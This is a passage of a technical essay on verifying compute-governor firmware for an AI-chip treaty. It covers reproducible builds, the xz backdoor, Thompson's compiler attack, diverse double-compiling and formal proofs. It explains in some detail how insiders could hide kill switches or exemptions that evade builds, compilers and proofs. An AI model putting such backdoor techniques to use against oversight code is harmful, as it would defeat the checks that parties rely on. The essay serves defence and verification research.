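Some of these causes stay hidden for a long time. One rebuilder reported that the search program grep was reproducible, but a developer who rebuilt it separately got a different file. The files differed because the build had been downloading translations from the internet. To find such problems early, testers use tools like disorderfs, which deliberately makes the file system behave inconsistently.

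Programmers sometimes try to make signatures reproducible by removing the random number, but David A. Wheeler warned on the project's mailing list that naive ways of doing this can reveal the private key. The parties can avoid this problem by signing only after they have compared their binaries. Each signature can then also serve as a statement that the signer reproduced the binary.

Two rival states checking one small program would do better to insist on identical files than to accept a few differing bytes that look harmless, because someone could hide a function in an unexplained difference. Researchers have built a tool that decides whether two differing files of Python software are equivalent. According to the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), at most 19.1% of the rebuilds in their study were identical to the published files, but the tool could establish equivalence for up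 to 78.9% of rebuilds from the same source. That is useful to a company with thousands of packages to check, but states that relied on such a tool would have to trust it as well.

### How often builds match

In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian must ship reproducible packages. Its systems now block new packages that rebuilders can't reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. That month, Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages in the next version of Debian were reproducible on ordinary PC processors, with 512 source packages still failing, and 97.7% were reproducible on 64-bit Arm processors.

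The reproducibility rate depends on how closely rebuilders copy the original conditions. For Debian's development branch, Levsen reported 97.6% on PC processors when rebuilders used the recorded build environment. In a test that deliberately varies the conditions, Reproducible Builds listed only 85.6% of packages in the same branch as reproducible. The higher figure is more relevant to a treaty, which could specify one exact environment, but a program that also passes the harsher test is less likely to cause disputes.

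Old software is harder to rebuild. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions published between 2018 and 2026, all of which the app store F-Droid had confirmed as reproducible. They managed to build 83%, and 94% of those still matched the originals. Missing components caused about three-quarters of the failures. An arms control agreement may last for decades, so both states would need to archive every tool and library, along with a computer that can run them.

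There is less evidence for firmware. OpenWrt, an operating system for home routers, now has a public page showing attempts to rebuild its firmware images, but the July report that announced it gives no overall success rate. Policy code should be easier to reproduce than a typical package, since it is one small program and its authors can plan for reproducibility from the start. But there is only one binary to match, so anything below 100% would be a failure.

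### The xz backdoor

In March 2024, the developer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to a test version of Debian were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, a compression tool that much other software depends on (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Someone with the authority to publish new versions of xz had apparently added a backdoor that interfered with the login check.

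Most of the backdoor was in the project's public repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data. The script that unpacked it and inserted it into the program during compilation was only in the release package, the bundle of source files that Linux distributors download. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), someone looking at the repository would have seen nothing amiss. The script acted only during builds of Debian or RPM packages, the two main package formats for Linux, on 64-bit PCs.

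Some build checks would have exposed this and others would not:

- **Rebuilding from the release package** would have missed it. Every rebuilder would have started with the same altered files and obtained the same binary, backdoor included.
- **Rebuilding on varied machines** would probably have missed it too, if all of them were building Debian packages on PCs. A plain build outside the packaging system would have given a different binary.
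- **Building from the repository as well** would have exposed it. Without the script, the hidden material stays inert in the test files, so the two binaries differ.
- **Comparing the release package with the repository** would have revealed the extra script, if a reviewer had picked it out from the legitimate differences.
- **Deleting the test files before compiling** would have left the script with nothing to insert.

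Comparing packages with their repositories can take a lot of work. According to the July report, Yan Li and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied 2,984 popular Python packages. The usual method of looking for a version label to find which version in the repository a package came from failed for 15% of them, leaving auditors with more than 10 million recorded changes to check. The researchers reduced that to fewer than 65,000 by matching the contents of the files instead.

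States can avoid the problem by having no separate release package. The hash they sign should cover the repository itself, and the repository should contain no file that a person can't read. Reviewers should also read the build scripts as carefully as the policy code, because a build script can change the program.

If the attacker had put the script in the public repository too, the binaries would have matched in every comparison. A reproducible build proves that the binary came from this source, but not that the source is free of malicious code. Juniper's firewall software could have been reproducible and still contained the replaced constant, because the intruder had changed the source code.

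### Thompson's compiler

Two states can also get matching binaries that contain a backdoor found in no source code. Ken Thompson explained how in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, then use the existing binary to compile each new version. Information can therefore pass from one binary to the next without appearing in the source. Thompson's example is the vertical tab, which has character code 11 and is written \v in C. To add support for \v, a programmer first puts the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new binary recognizes \v, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler inherits it from the binary that compiled it.

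A backdoor can persist in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept a secret password in addition to the real one.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions whenever someone compiles it.
3. The attacker compiles this version and installs it as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

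Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler and the login program will find nothing wrong. Recompiling both programs doesn't remove the additions, because the compiler binary reinserts them each time.

A corrupted compiler could do the same to the 4,096-chip rule by recognising the routine that counts chips and making it skip certain serial numbers. If both states used that compiler on the approved source, their binaries and hashes would match, but both binaries would skip those serial numbers.

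According to Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described this kind of attack in 1974, in a security review of an earlier operating system. Thompson built a working version and used it on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected it, but according to the notes in *trusting trust*, a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. The code survives, and Cox (2023) returned to it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, 40 years after the lecture. If the story about the extra byte is true, a reproducibility test would have caught that copy, but only because of a bug that a more careful attacker would have fixed.

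One response is to record what happens during a build. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki, whose work the June report summarises, argue that a rebuild can't confirm that the original build used the intended tools. Their system keeps a tamper-evident record of the files a build opens. The record would show which compiler ran, but not what was inside it. Another system, Kettle, has the processor sign a record of the build. That signature depends on the processor's manufacturer, so it would do little to reassure a state that distrusts that company's home country.

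### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's dissertation develops a direct test for Thompson's attack, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. The test uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the first.

Let compile(S, C) stand for the binary that compiler C produces from source S. The compiler under suspicion is a binary, A, and its published source is S_A. Its maker says a parent compiler with source S_P produced A. The parent is often an earlier version, and S_P may be the same as S_A. The unrelated compiler is T.

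Before the test, the checker should repeat the maker's own process with the maker's own compilers and confirm that it produces A. A corrupted compiler passes this check, but a failure shows that the checker lacks some information about the build. The test itself then has three steps:

1. stage1 = compile(S_P, T)
2. stage2 = compile(S_A, stage1)
3. Check that stage2 = A, bit for bit.

The parent compiler and stage1 will be different files, because different compilers almost never produce the same binary from the same source. But both are translations of S_P, so they should do the same thing when they run, just as two compilers' versions of a program that adds 2 and 2 will both print 4. The test compares the binaries they produce when they compile S_A, so those binaries should match.

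Suppose that A contains a backdoor that is not in S_A. If stage2 matches A, it contains the same backdoor, byte for byte, and stage1 must have inserted it when producing stage2. Nothing in S_P specifies this behaviour, so it must have come from T. T would therefore need a hidden function that recognises this particular compiler's source and plants exactly the same backdoor. Because T is not descended from A or its ancestors, an attacker who corrupted them would also have to subvert T in the same way.

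The argument depends on several assumptions:

- T has to compile S_P correctly, including any unusual features of the language that S_P uses.
- The compiler that S_P describes has to be deterministic, which means that it always gives the same output for the same input.
- The checker needs good reason to believe that T, the computers and the comparison tool contain nothing that would alter this test. T can be slow or faulty, or even malicious in some other respect.
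- Reviewers have to read S_A and S_P, because a match shows only that A corresponds to its source. A backdoor in plain view in the source would pass.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that if the assumptions hold and the recompiled binary stage2 is identical to the compiler binary A, then A corresponds to its source code S_A. Wheeler also proved that an honest compiler always matches stage2 under normal conditions, so a mismatch means that at least one assumption is false.

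### Wheeler's demonstrations

Wheeler first tried the method on the Tiny C Compiler, with the much larger GNU compiler, GCC, as T. The results didn't match. After a long search, Wheeler found two innocent causes. The small compiler mishandled certain 8-bit numbers, which made it choose longer instructions than necessary. It also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without clearing the other two bytes. Once Wheeler worked around both problems, the files matched exactly.

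Another demonstration used two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one that a researcher had deliberately corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source, so both would have passed an ordinary self-test. Wheeler's method produced a match for the clean compiler but not for the corrupted one. The section that differed showed that the corrupted compiler contained code to detect a login program, which no compiler has a good reason to do.

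Wheeler then applied the method to GCC, with an Intel compiler as T. This showed that the method works on a large compiler in everyday use, but the preparation was difficult. Wheeler tried to test the copy of GCC shipped with Fedora Linux but failed because Fedora hadn't kept enough information to recreate it. Intel's compiler also rejected the source of several newer versions of GCC. Wheeler settled on version 3.0.4 and built a fresh binary to test. The demonstration left out the assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished binary. An attacker could corrupt those too, so the parties to a treaty would have to include them in the test.

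### A compiler from each side

Rival states are well placed to use this method because each can supply its own compiler T. Suppose they agree on one compiler, A, for building the policy code. State X tests A with its compiler T_X, and state Y tests A with T_Y. Each state needs to trust only its own compiler and doesn't have to show it to the other. Wheeler suggests that T could be a secret compiler that its owner never releases, which an attacker would find very hard to prepare for.

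If both tests succeed, a third country can be confident in A without fully trusting either state. A hidden backdoor would need matching corruption in T_X and T_Y, which would require the rivals to conspire or someone to infiltrate both. Once A has passed, the states can use it to compile each new version of the policy code and compare hashes as usual.

The extra stage in Wheeler's method lets the states test A by checking whether two files are identical. It would be simpler for each state to skip this test and compile the policy code with its own compiler, but the two binaries would then differ almost everywhere, and no general method can decide whether two different binaries always do the same thing.

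A mismatch would not show which side was at fault. A state that wanted to delay the treaty could supply a compiler that produced the wrong output and then demand an investigation. But both sides could examine the files and trace the differing bytes to a cause, as Wheeler did with the Tiny C Compiler. A state that refused to explain its own result would look responsible for the failure.

The two compilers also have to be independent of A. Many modern compilers share code with GCC or LLVM, so even a nationally branded compiler may share code with A. A state could instead use an old compiler on an old computer, since a compiler written before the policy code existed is unlikely to contain a trigger for it. The same reasoning led Kütt and Glaser to the 6502 processor. A compiler with a proof of correctness would also be a good choice for T. The parties can make this easier by choosing a small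 compiler for A, written in standard C that many other compilers can compile.

### Starting from 357 bytes

A state that trusts no existing compiler can build one starting from a very small program. Developers traditionally build operating systems from ready-made binaries that they take for granted. For Guix, a version of Linux, these came to about 250 megabytes, and *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) called auditing them next to impossible. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that the project could build more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program.

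That program, hex0, comes from the stage0 project. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the byte each pair stands for. Its own source is a list of such pairs with comments. The pair 58, for example, is an instruction that fetches a number from memory. The program is 357 pairs long, so a person with the processor's manual can check every one by hand.

From there, each tool builds a slightly more capable one:

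1. Hex0 builds a series of small tools that let programmers write names for instructions and memory locations in place of raw numbers.
2. Those tools build M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of the language C.
3. M2-Planet compiles Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C that run a second, more capable C compiler.
4. That compiler builds a version of the Tiny C Compiler, which leads to an old version of GCC and then to newer ones.

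Thompson's attack needs a corrupted binary to pass the backdoor on, and this chain starts with a binary small enough to check completely. Reviewers still have to read the source of every later step, including the very long source of an old GCC. For policy code, the parties might be able to stop at one of the small compilers if the code it produced ran fast enough for the governor. They could also use the bootstrapped compiler as T in Wheeler's test to check a modern compiler without trusting any other.

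The result has gaps, hence the "almost" in the title of LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023). Guix still directed the first builds with a 25-megabyte program, about 73,000 times the size of the seed. The builds also ran on an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which could in principle alter the files as the tools wrote them. In 2023 the chain worked only on PC processors, and support for Arm and RISC-V, an open processor design, was still in development. A governor with a different processor would not need its own chain, because a compiler on a PC can produce instructions for another type of chip.

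The processor that runs the chain could also be corrupt. Thompson warned that backdoors become harder to detect at lower levels, and gave microcode, the built-in code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions, as an example. If both states used processors with the same hidden flaw, they could get the same corrupted binary, and their hashes would match. They could make this much less likely by repeating the whole process on machines from different manufacturers and different decades, since the final binary should be identical on all of them.

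## Proving that the source code meets its specification

A tested compiler and a reproducible build link the governor's binary to the source code that both sides reviewed. Without a formal proof, the parties still rely on the reviewers to have noticed any place where that code departs from the specification.

### A proof for the 4,096-chip rule

Suppose the governors have finished exchanging messages. The policy code now holds a list with one entry for each chip in the data centre. An entry is 1 if the chip would join the job and 0 if it wouldn't. The code adds up the entries and compares the total with the limit:

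```
count = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    count = count + joined[i]
    i = i + 1
verdict = (count <= 4096)
```

Here n is the length of the list, and joined[i] is entry number i, counting from 0. The authors of the proof attach three statements to this code:

- The **precondition** is what must be true before the code runs. In this case, n is at most 1,000,000 and every entry is 0 or 1.
- The **postcondition** is what must be true afterwards. The verdict is yes exactly when the entries add up to at most 4,096.
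- The **invariant** is true at the start of every round of the loop and again when the loop ends. Here, i is at most n, and count equals the sum of the first i entries.

Write S(i) for the sum of the first i entries, so that S(n) is the size of the job. The proof then takes four steps:

1. **The invariant is true at the start.** Both i and count are 0, and the sum of no entries is 0.
2. **Each round preserves it.** If count = S(i) before a round, then afterwards count = S(i) + joined[i] = S(i + 1), and i has also gone up by one.
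3. **The loop ends.** The difference n − i shrinks by one every round, and the loop stops when it reaches 0.
4. **The verdict is right.** When the loop stops, i = n, so count = S(n). Comparing count with 4,096 is the same as comparing the size of the job with 4,096.

These few lines cover every possible list. There are 2^1,000,000 lists of the maximum length alone, so nobody could test them all.

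At step 2, a proof tool also checks whether the new total fits in the memory set aside for `count`. A 32-bit counter is easily large enough for a million chips, but with a 16-bit counter the proof fails, which exposes the overflow even if nobody thought to test a very large job.

If an insider adds one line at the end, `if request == K: verdict = yes`, where K is a secret 128-bit number, step 4 splits into two cases. For every other request number, the old argument still works. When the request number is K, the verdict is yes whatever the job's size, so the proof would have to show that such a job never links more than 4,096 chips. It can't, because the job might link 4,097. Many tools print the values for which a step fails, and here those would include K, which random testing would take about 10^22 years to find. If the insider instead exempted certain serial numbers, the proof would fail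 earlier, at step 2, because an exempt chip adds 1 to the true sum and nothing to `count`.

A more careful insider could store only a hash of K. The tool then couldn't work out K, but it also couldn't show that no request has that hash, so the proof would still fail.

Tampering with the statements would work better for the insider. If the precondition includes "the request number is not K", the proof succeeds. Proof tools offer some protection, because they require a proof that the precondition holds wherever the routine is called. The condition therefore passes from each routine to its caller until it reaches the edge of the governor, where messages arrive from outside and could contain any number. Reviewers have to read the preconditions at that edge, and the postconditions, very carefully. They can worry less about the invariants inside, since a wrong invariant can make a proof fail but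 can't make a false claim provable.

A failed proof doesn't show that the code violates its specification. For example, "count is at most i" is a true invariant of the honest code, but it is too weak for step 4, so a proof that relied on it would fail. Whoever offers the code then has to find a stronger invariant or rewrite the code.

### Three ways to build a proof

In model checking, a tool explores the states a program can reach and looks for one that breaks the rule. The tool needs little human help, and when it finds a violation, it gives the inputs that cause the violation. But the number of states grows very quickly, so many tools for software follow each loop for only a fixed number of rounds. If a loop goes through a list of chips, a check of the first 100 rounds would miss an exemption for the chip at position 101.

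Deductive verification is the method used in the four steps above. Programmers write the preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the source code. A tool turns each step into a logical formula, and an automatic solver tries to prove it. The method handles loops of any length, but people usually have to supply the invariants, and they must trust the tool and the solver.

In interactive proof, the author writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. A much smaller program, the proof checker, then confirms that every step follows the rules of logic, so the reader doesn't need to trust the person or program that found the proof. This method has traditionally taken the most work, but it can handle almost any property that people can state exactly, including noninterference.

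Some projects prove properties only of a model of the program. Amazon's cloud division does this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's project site, Amazon's engineers wrote an executable model in Lean, proved security properties of it, and compared its outputs with those of the production code on many inputs. This works well for catching honest mistakes, but it would not reassure a rival, because the comparison is a form of testing and would miss a function with a 128-bit trigger in the production code. Treaty parties therefore need a proof about the source code itself.

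### Rice's theorem and the eBPF verifier

The two sides cannot rely on a program that detects hidden functions in every piece of code, because no such program can exist. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no method can examine every program and always decide correctly whether it has that behaviour.

If a detector could always tell whether policy code contains a working kill switch, it could also tell whether any given program eventually finishes. For any program P, we can write policy code that first runs P and then refuses every job forever, and this code has a working kill switch exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always tell whether a program finishes, so no such detector can exist. A real governor has finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but this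 is little help in practice because one megabyte of memory has 2^8,388,608 possible states.

Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works on all programs. People can still prove something about one particular program, as in the four steps. They can also build a tool that sometimes returns "don't know". A treaty could treat that result as a rejection, and programmers would then have to write code that the tool can handle.

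Restricting the programming language makes it easier to prove that code meets its specification. Linux, for example, lets programs add small pieces of code to its kernel, written in a restricted form called eBPF. Before the code runs, a verifier in the kernel follows its possible paths and tracks the range of values each variable could have. It rejects any code that might read memory it shouldn't or never finish. The verifier originally limited each program to 4,096 instructions and banned all loops, although later versions accept loops with a clear end. It also rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

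The verifier has had serious bugs. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that it miscalculated the range of certain 32-bit values, so a program could pass the verifier and still overwrite the kernel's memory. Paul used this bug at a hacking contest to take full control of a Linux computer. After several similar flaws, many versions of Linux stopped ordinary users from loading eBPF code by default. The verifier is more than 20,000 lines of C and produces no proof that others could check, so every user has to trust all of it.

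It also checks only for safety, so it would pass code that exempted certain chips, because counting wrongly doesn't damage memory. But a similar language could be useful for rules that change often. If states updated a threshold every ten minutes, as Dalrymple proposes, nobody would have time to write a new proof by hand for each update. The states could instead write each rule in a small language without open-ended loops, and prove once that the governor correctly carries out any rule in that language.

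### seL4 and the HACMS helicopter

The best-known proof of a whole working program is for seL4, an operating system kernel that isolates the other programs on a device from one another. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) ranks it as the most significant achievement in practical formal verification. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's 8,700 lines of C could do only what its specification allowed. The proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and about 20 person-years of work, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools. Testing had already found 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144.

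Klein and colleagues estimated that they could verify a new kernel similar to seL4 in six person-years. Policy code for a simple rule might well be smaller than seL4, so even if verification still took as much labour as it did in 2009, it would be cheap by the standards of arms control.

In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues added a proof that a suitably configured seL4 stops information from flowing between separated programs, except along permitted routes. They first had to settle choices that the original specification had left open, such as which program runs next, because refinement may not preserve secrecy. The proof does not cover leaks through timing.

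The original proof also assumed that several things were correct, including the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware. These make up its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold. Later work extended the proof to the binary, which removed the compiler from seL4's trusted base on some processors.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested verified software against attackers in a programme called HACMS, which ended in 2017. At the start, its team of professional hackers easily took over an ordinary small drone. Engineers then rebuilt the software of that drone and of Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter, around seL4 and other verified parts. The hackers had six weeks with the helicopter's software and control of one section of its computer, but they could not break out of that section or disrupt the flight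 controls.

This is good evidence that the separation worked, especially because much of the other software, including a copy of Linux, had no proof. But the hackers were outsiders who had not helped write the specification, whereas a rival state would have helped write the specification for a governor.

### Firmware at Nvidia and Intel

Nvidia already uses proof tools for some of its security firmware. It adopted SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that supports deductive verification. According to a 2022 case study by AdaCore, the company that sells the tools, five Nvidia engineers converted most of two security programs from C to SPARK in a three-month trial. By 2022, more than 50 Nvidia developers had training in the language, and products with SPARK components were on sale. Petrie and Aarne note that each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains between 10 and 40 small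 control processors, whose security logic appears to be formally verified.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has staff who could write verified policy code, but its existing proofs would do little to reassure the Chinese regulator. Companies often use SPARK to prove that a program is free of certain errors, such as reading past the end of a list. A program can be free of those errors and still contain a kill switch. Outsiders also can't rerun a proof about source code that Nvidia keeps private.

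Intel has published more about its TDX Module, firmware that isolates customers' virtual machines from each other and from the company that runs the server. Like a governor, it is open-source, runs with high privileges and has to handle hostile requests. Google had already reviewed TDX with static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) says that this review found many ways to attack TDX but could not give a formal guarantee.

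In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026) applied six automatic tools to the production code. They chose 22 of the module's 108 interface functions and derived 418 tasks from them, such as confirming that a function rejects an invalid input with the right error code. The work took 10 to 12 person-months. With a limit of one hour per task, 59% of the tasks were solved by at least one tool. The most successful tool solved 237, the next solved 117, and three solved none.

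Many of the failures happened before any reasoning began, because the tools couldn't process common firmware idioms. Others would affect a governor more directly. Many tasks needed a condition on every entry in a table of memory addresses, and a governor's list of chips is such a table. Beyer and colleagues had to write these conditions as loops, and the tools handled those loops poorly. The researchers also left noninterference, and guarantees that something eventually happens, for future work because the tools weren't ready. Those are close to the properties that would protect the inspected party from leaks and kill switches.

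*From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026) describes a second project that went further. Intel and Princeton University verified eight sequences of operations, such as setting up a virtual machine, that together involve 25 functions. They first proved that each function meets a contract of preconditions and postconditions. They then replaced each function's body with its contract and checked the sequence as a whole. All eight checks succeeded, whereas without contracts every one exceeded a two-hour limit.

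Huang also reports that some tools gave wrong results on firmware code without an error message, so Intel contributed small tests with known answers to catch this. States should run tests like these before they trust a tool's results.

The contrast with seL4 suggests that the parties should write new policy code with the proof in mind. Intel's engineers had much of their trouble because they were trying to verify firmware that others had written for speed and close control of the hardware.

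### AI-written proofs

AI has sharply reduced the labour of proving that code meets its specification. In September 2025, researchers published a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which AI models had to write both a program and its proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language with automatic solvers, 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean. The researchers also found that the success rate for writing only the proofs in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of the problems were small, and models have improved a great deal since.

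A larger example followed in 2026. At the end of July, Breitner, a developer of Lean, started experimenting with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a proof checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false statement (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The first approach was too slow, and Breitner gave it up after a few weeks. By mid-October a second attempt, con-leche, was shipping with Lean (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. An older project to verify a Lean checker by more traditional means had been going for years.

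Verified programs can be fast, despite their reputation for being slow. The verified checker con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than Lean's official checker, and it checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Breitner has been updating con-leche's proof as other developers change the official checker. Policy code would need the same continual work, because a proof applies to only one version of a program and every amendment needs a new proof.

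### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. They didn't rely on Alpöge's reputation or Anthropic's:

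1. **The statement came from elsewhere.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. **Many people processed the same files.** Dozens of them compiled the proof and obtained identical export files, which list its logical steps.
3. **Software compared the statements.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
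4. **Several checkers accepted the export.** Different people had written them, in different programming languages.

The export matters because a Lean file is also a program, and compiling it can run whatever code its author put there. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes isolating another huge AI-written proof from the rest of the computer before compiling it, in case it deleted files. An export contains only data, so a state could accept a proof even from a hostile state and check it on an isolated machine.

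*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, checked the proof in under 28 minutes. At another university, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks and published the scripts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* so that anyone could run them again. Mathematicians had accepted the proof before anyone could explain all of it, and Rubinstein was also writing a guide for human readers. Two days after the announcement, the guide had reached 265 pages and still depended on 13 unproved hypotheses.

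A proof about policy code could work the same way. One state, or its AI, could write the proof, and every other state could check it without reading it or trusting its source.

### Agreeing on the statement

The checkers confirmed that the proof led to a particular statement. People had to decide that this statement meant the Riemann hypothesis.

Xena gives a simple example of how such a decision can go wrong. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking version in Lean is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake because nobody could prove the false version, but a wrong statement that is easy to prove is more dangerous because the mistake could go unnoticed.

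Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a faulty formal statement of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, and Karazoupis used this to replace an exact equation with a much weaker condition. The primes 3 and 3 then counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because it did prove the statement in the file. Karazoupis then examined 999,998 even numbers, and the supposed solution was wrong for all but one.

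A drafter could do the same to the 4,096-chip rule by writing "4,096 − size = 0" and claiming it means that the job uses exactly its full allowance. With Lean's subtraction, the condition is also true of a job on 40,000 chips. Using more checkers wouldn't catch this, because they all check the same statement.

The parties also cannot rely on software to translate the treaty into formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity when translating mathematical prose into formal language, and that the task is harder than deciding whether programs finish. Treaty language is usually vaguer than mathematics. Like Rice's theorem, the result rules out only an algorithm that works for every text, so people can still agree on the meaning of one short text.

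The definitions in a specification for policy code would be harder to check than those in a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis refers to objects that mathematicians have studied for well over a century, and nobody gains from misdefining them. The specification would define its own terms, such as "job", "silent chip" and "deadline", and the states writing those definitions would have opposing interests.

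### Hidden axioms and errors in checkers

Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. If someone slips in a false one, such as "no request has the number K", the checker will accept conclusions that may be false. An added axiom is easy to detect in Lean, where one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

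A proof about a device needs more axioms than that, because it depends on assumptions about the hardware. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes verified firmware for a small device that signs financial transactions. Its trusted base includes a compiler, an interpreter, the code that handles events, and functions assumed without proof to behave as described. This list grows only when the device gains new hardware actions or basic functions, not when programmers extend the verified application. The parties should agree on such a list for the governor and sign it along with the specification, so that any later addition is easy to notice.

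Checkers can also be wrong. In July 2026 the researcher Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's official checker accepted it because of a bug, and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it because of a different bug. The developers fixed the official checker within an hour of receiving a clear report. An AI system from OpenAI then found more mistakes in the official checker, all of which nanoda would have caught.

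Another false proof appeared to pass a checker but never did. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean's display marking a very short proof as correct because of a fault in how Lean handled pieces of text. Ilunga found the fault with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The version of Lean that Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof had the same fault, which is one more reason to recheck the exported file with separate software.

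Rival states can reduce these risks by each writing their own checker. A checker is small compared with the proofs it reads, and Breitner already counts 36 for Lean. The checkers have to be independent, however. One well-known checker had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design. A state could also keep its checker secret, just as it could keep a compiler secret, so that nobody could search it for bugs to exploit with a false proof. If the secret checker rejected a proof, the state would have to point to the faulty step, and the others could examine it themselves.

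Con-leche's proof deals with programming mistakes in the checker, but its developers still had to trust the software that compiles and runs it. They therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's. The proof of con-leche also assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions, which is about as safe an assumption as two governments could share.

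### Bugs around verified code

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that coordinate groups of computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. In one case, a crash in the proving software led the tools to report that the code had passed.

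Governors would have the same weak points. They exchange messages over a network, so the code that unpacks those messages needs a proof as much as the code that counts chips does. Security hardware has had similar problems. *Cerisier* (2026) reports that researchers used several verification methods on VRASED, a design that lets a small device prove what software it holds, and that others later found various errors in how those methods had been applied.

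Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. Auditors of verified policy code can therefore spend most of their time on the specification, the tools and the unverified code around the proven part. A saboteur will reason the same way, so planted flaws are likely to be there too.

Researchers disagree about how much confidence all this deserves. Dalrymple says that in software "the defender just wins" when attack and defence are both as capable as possible, and cites HACMS as having shown that engineers can build systems with no exploitable software bugs. In Dalrymple's view, the remaining work, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them, is development rather than new research. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They call formal verification labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex software or hardware, and they class it as an ambitious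 option even for a narrow design. They would like better automated provers first, and would combine proofs with conventional tests and attacks by expert teams.

Dalrymple's claim goes further than the evidence from HACMS, since six weeks of failed attacks can't show that a system has no exploitable bugs. But the objection about labour that Baker and colleagues raised in 2025 is now much weaker, because AI has since written and proved con-leche in a single season. Dalrymple's optimism now looks reasonable for a few thousand lines of policy code designed for proof. Intel's results support the caution of Baker and colleagues about an AI chip's drivers and existing firmware, and a treaty should not depend on anyone verifying those soon.

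## Carrying the proof to the compiled binary

A formal proof about policy code usually concerns the source code, but a governor runs a binary. If the compiler mistranslates one comparison, the governor gives wrong verdicts even though the proof is valid. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal the error if both states used the same compiler. Wheeler's double-compiling test wouldn't reveal it either, because it checks only that a compiler matches its source, and an ordinary compiler bug is in the compiler's source too.

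### How compilation can break a proof

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct output. The researchers compiled it with several compilers and ran the binaries. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

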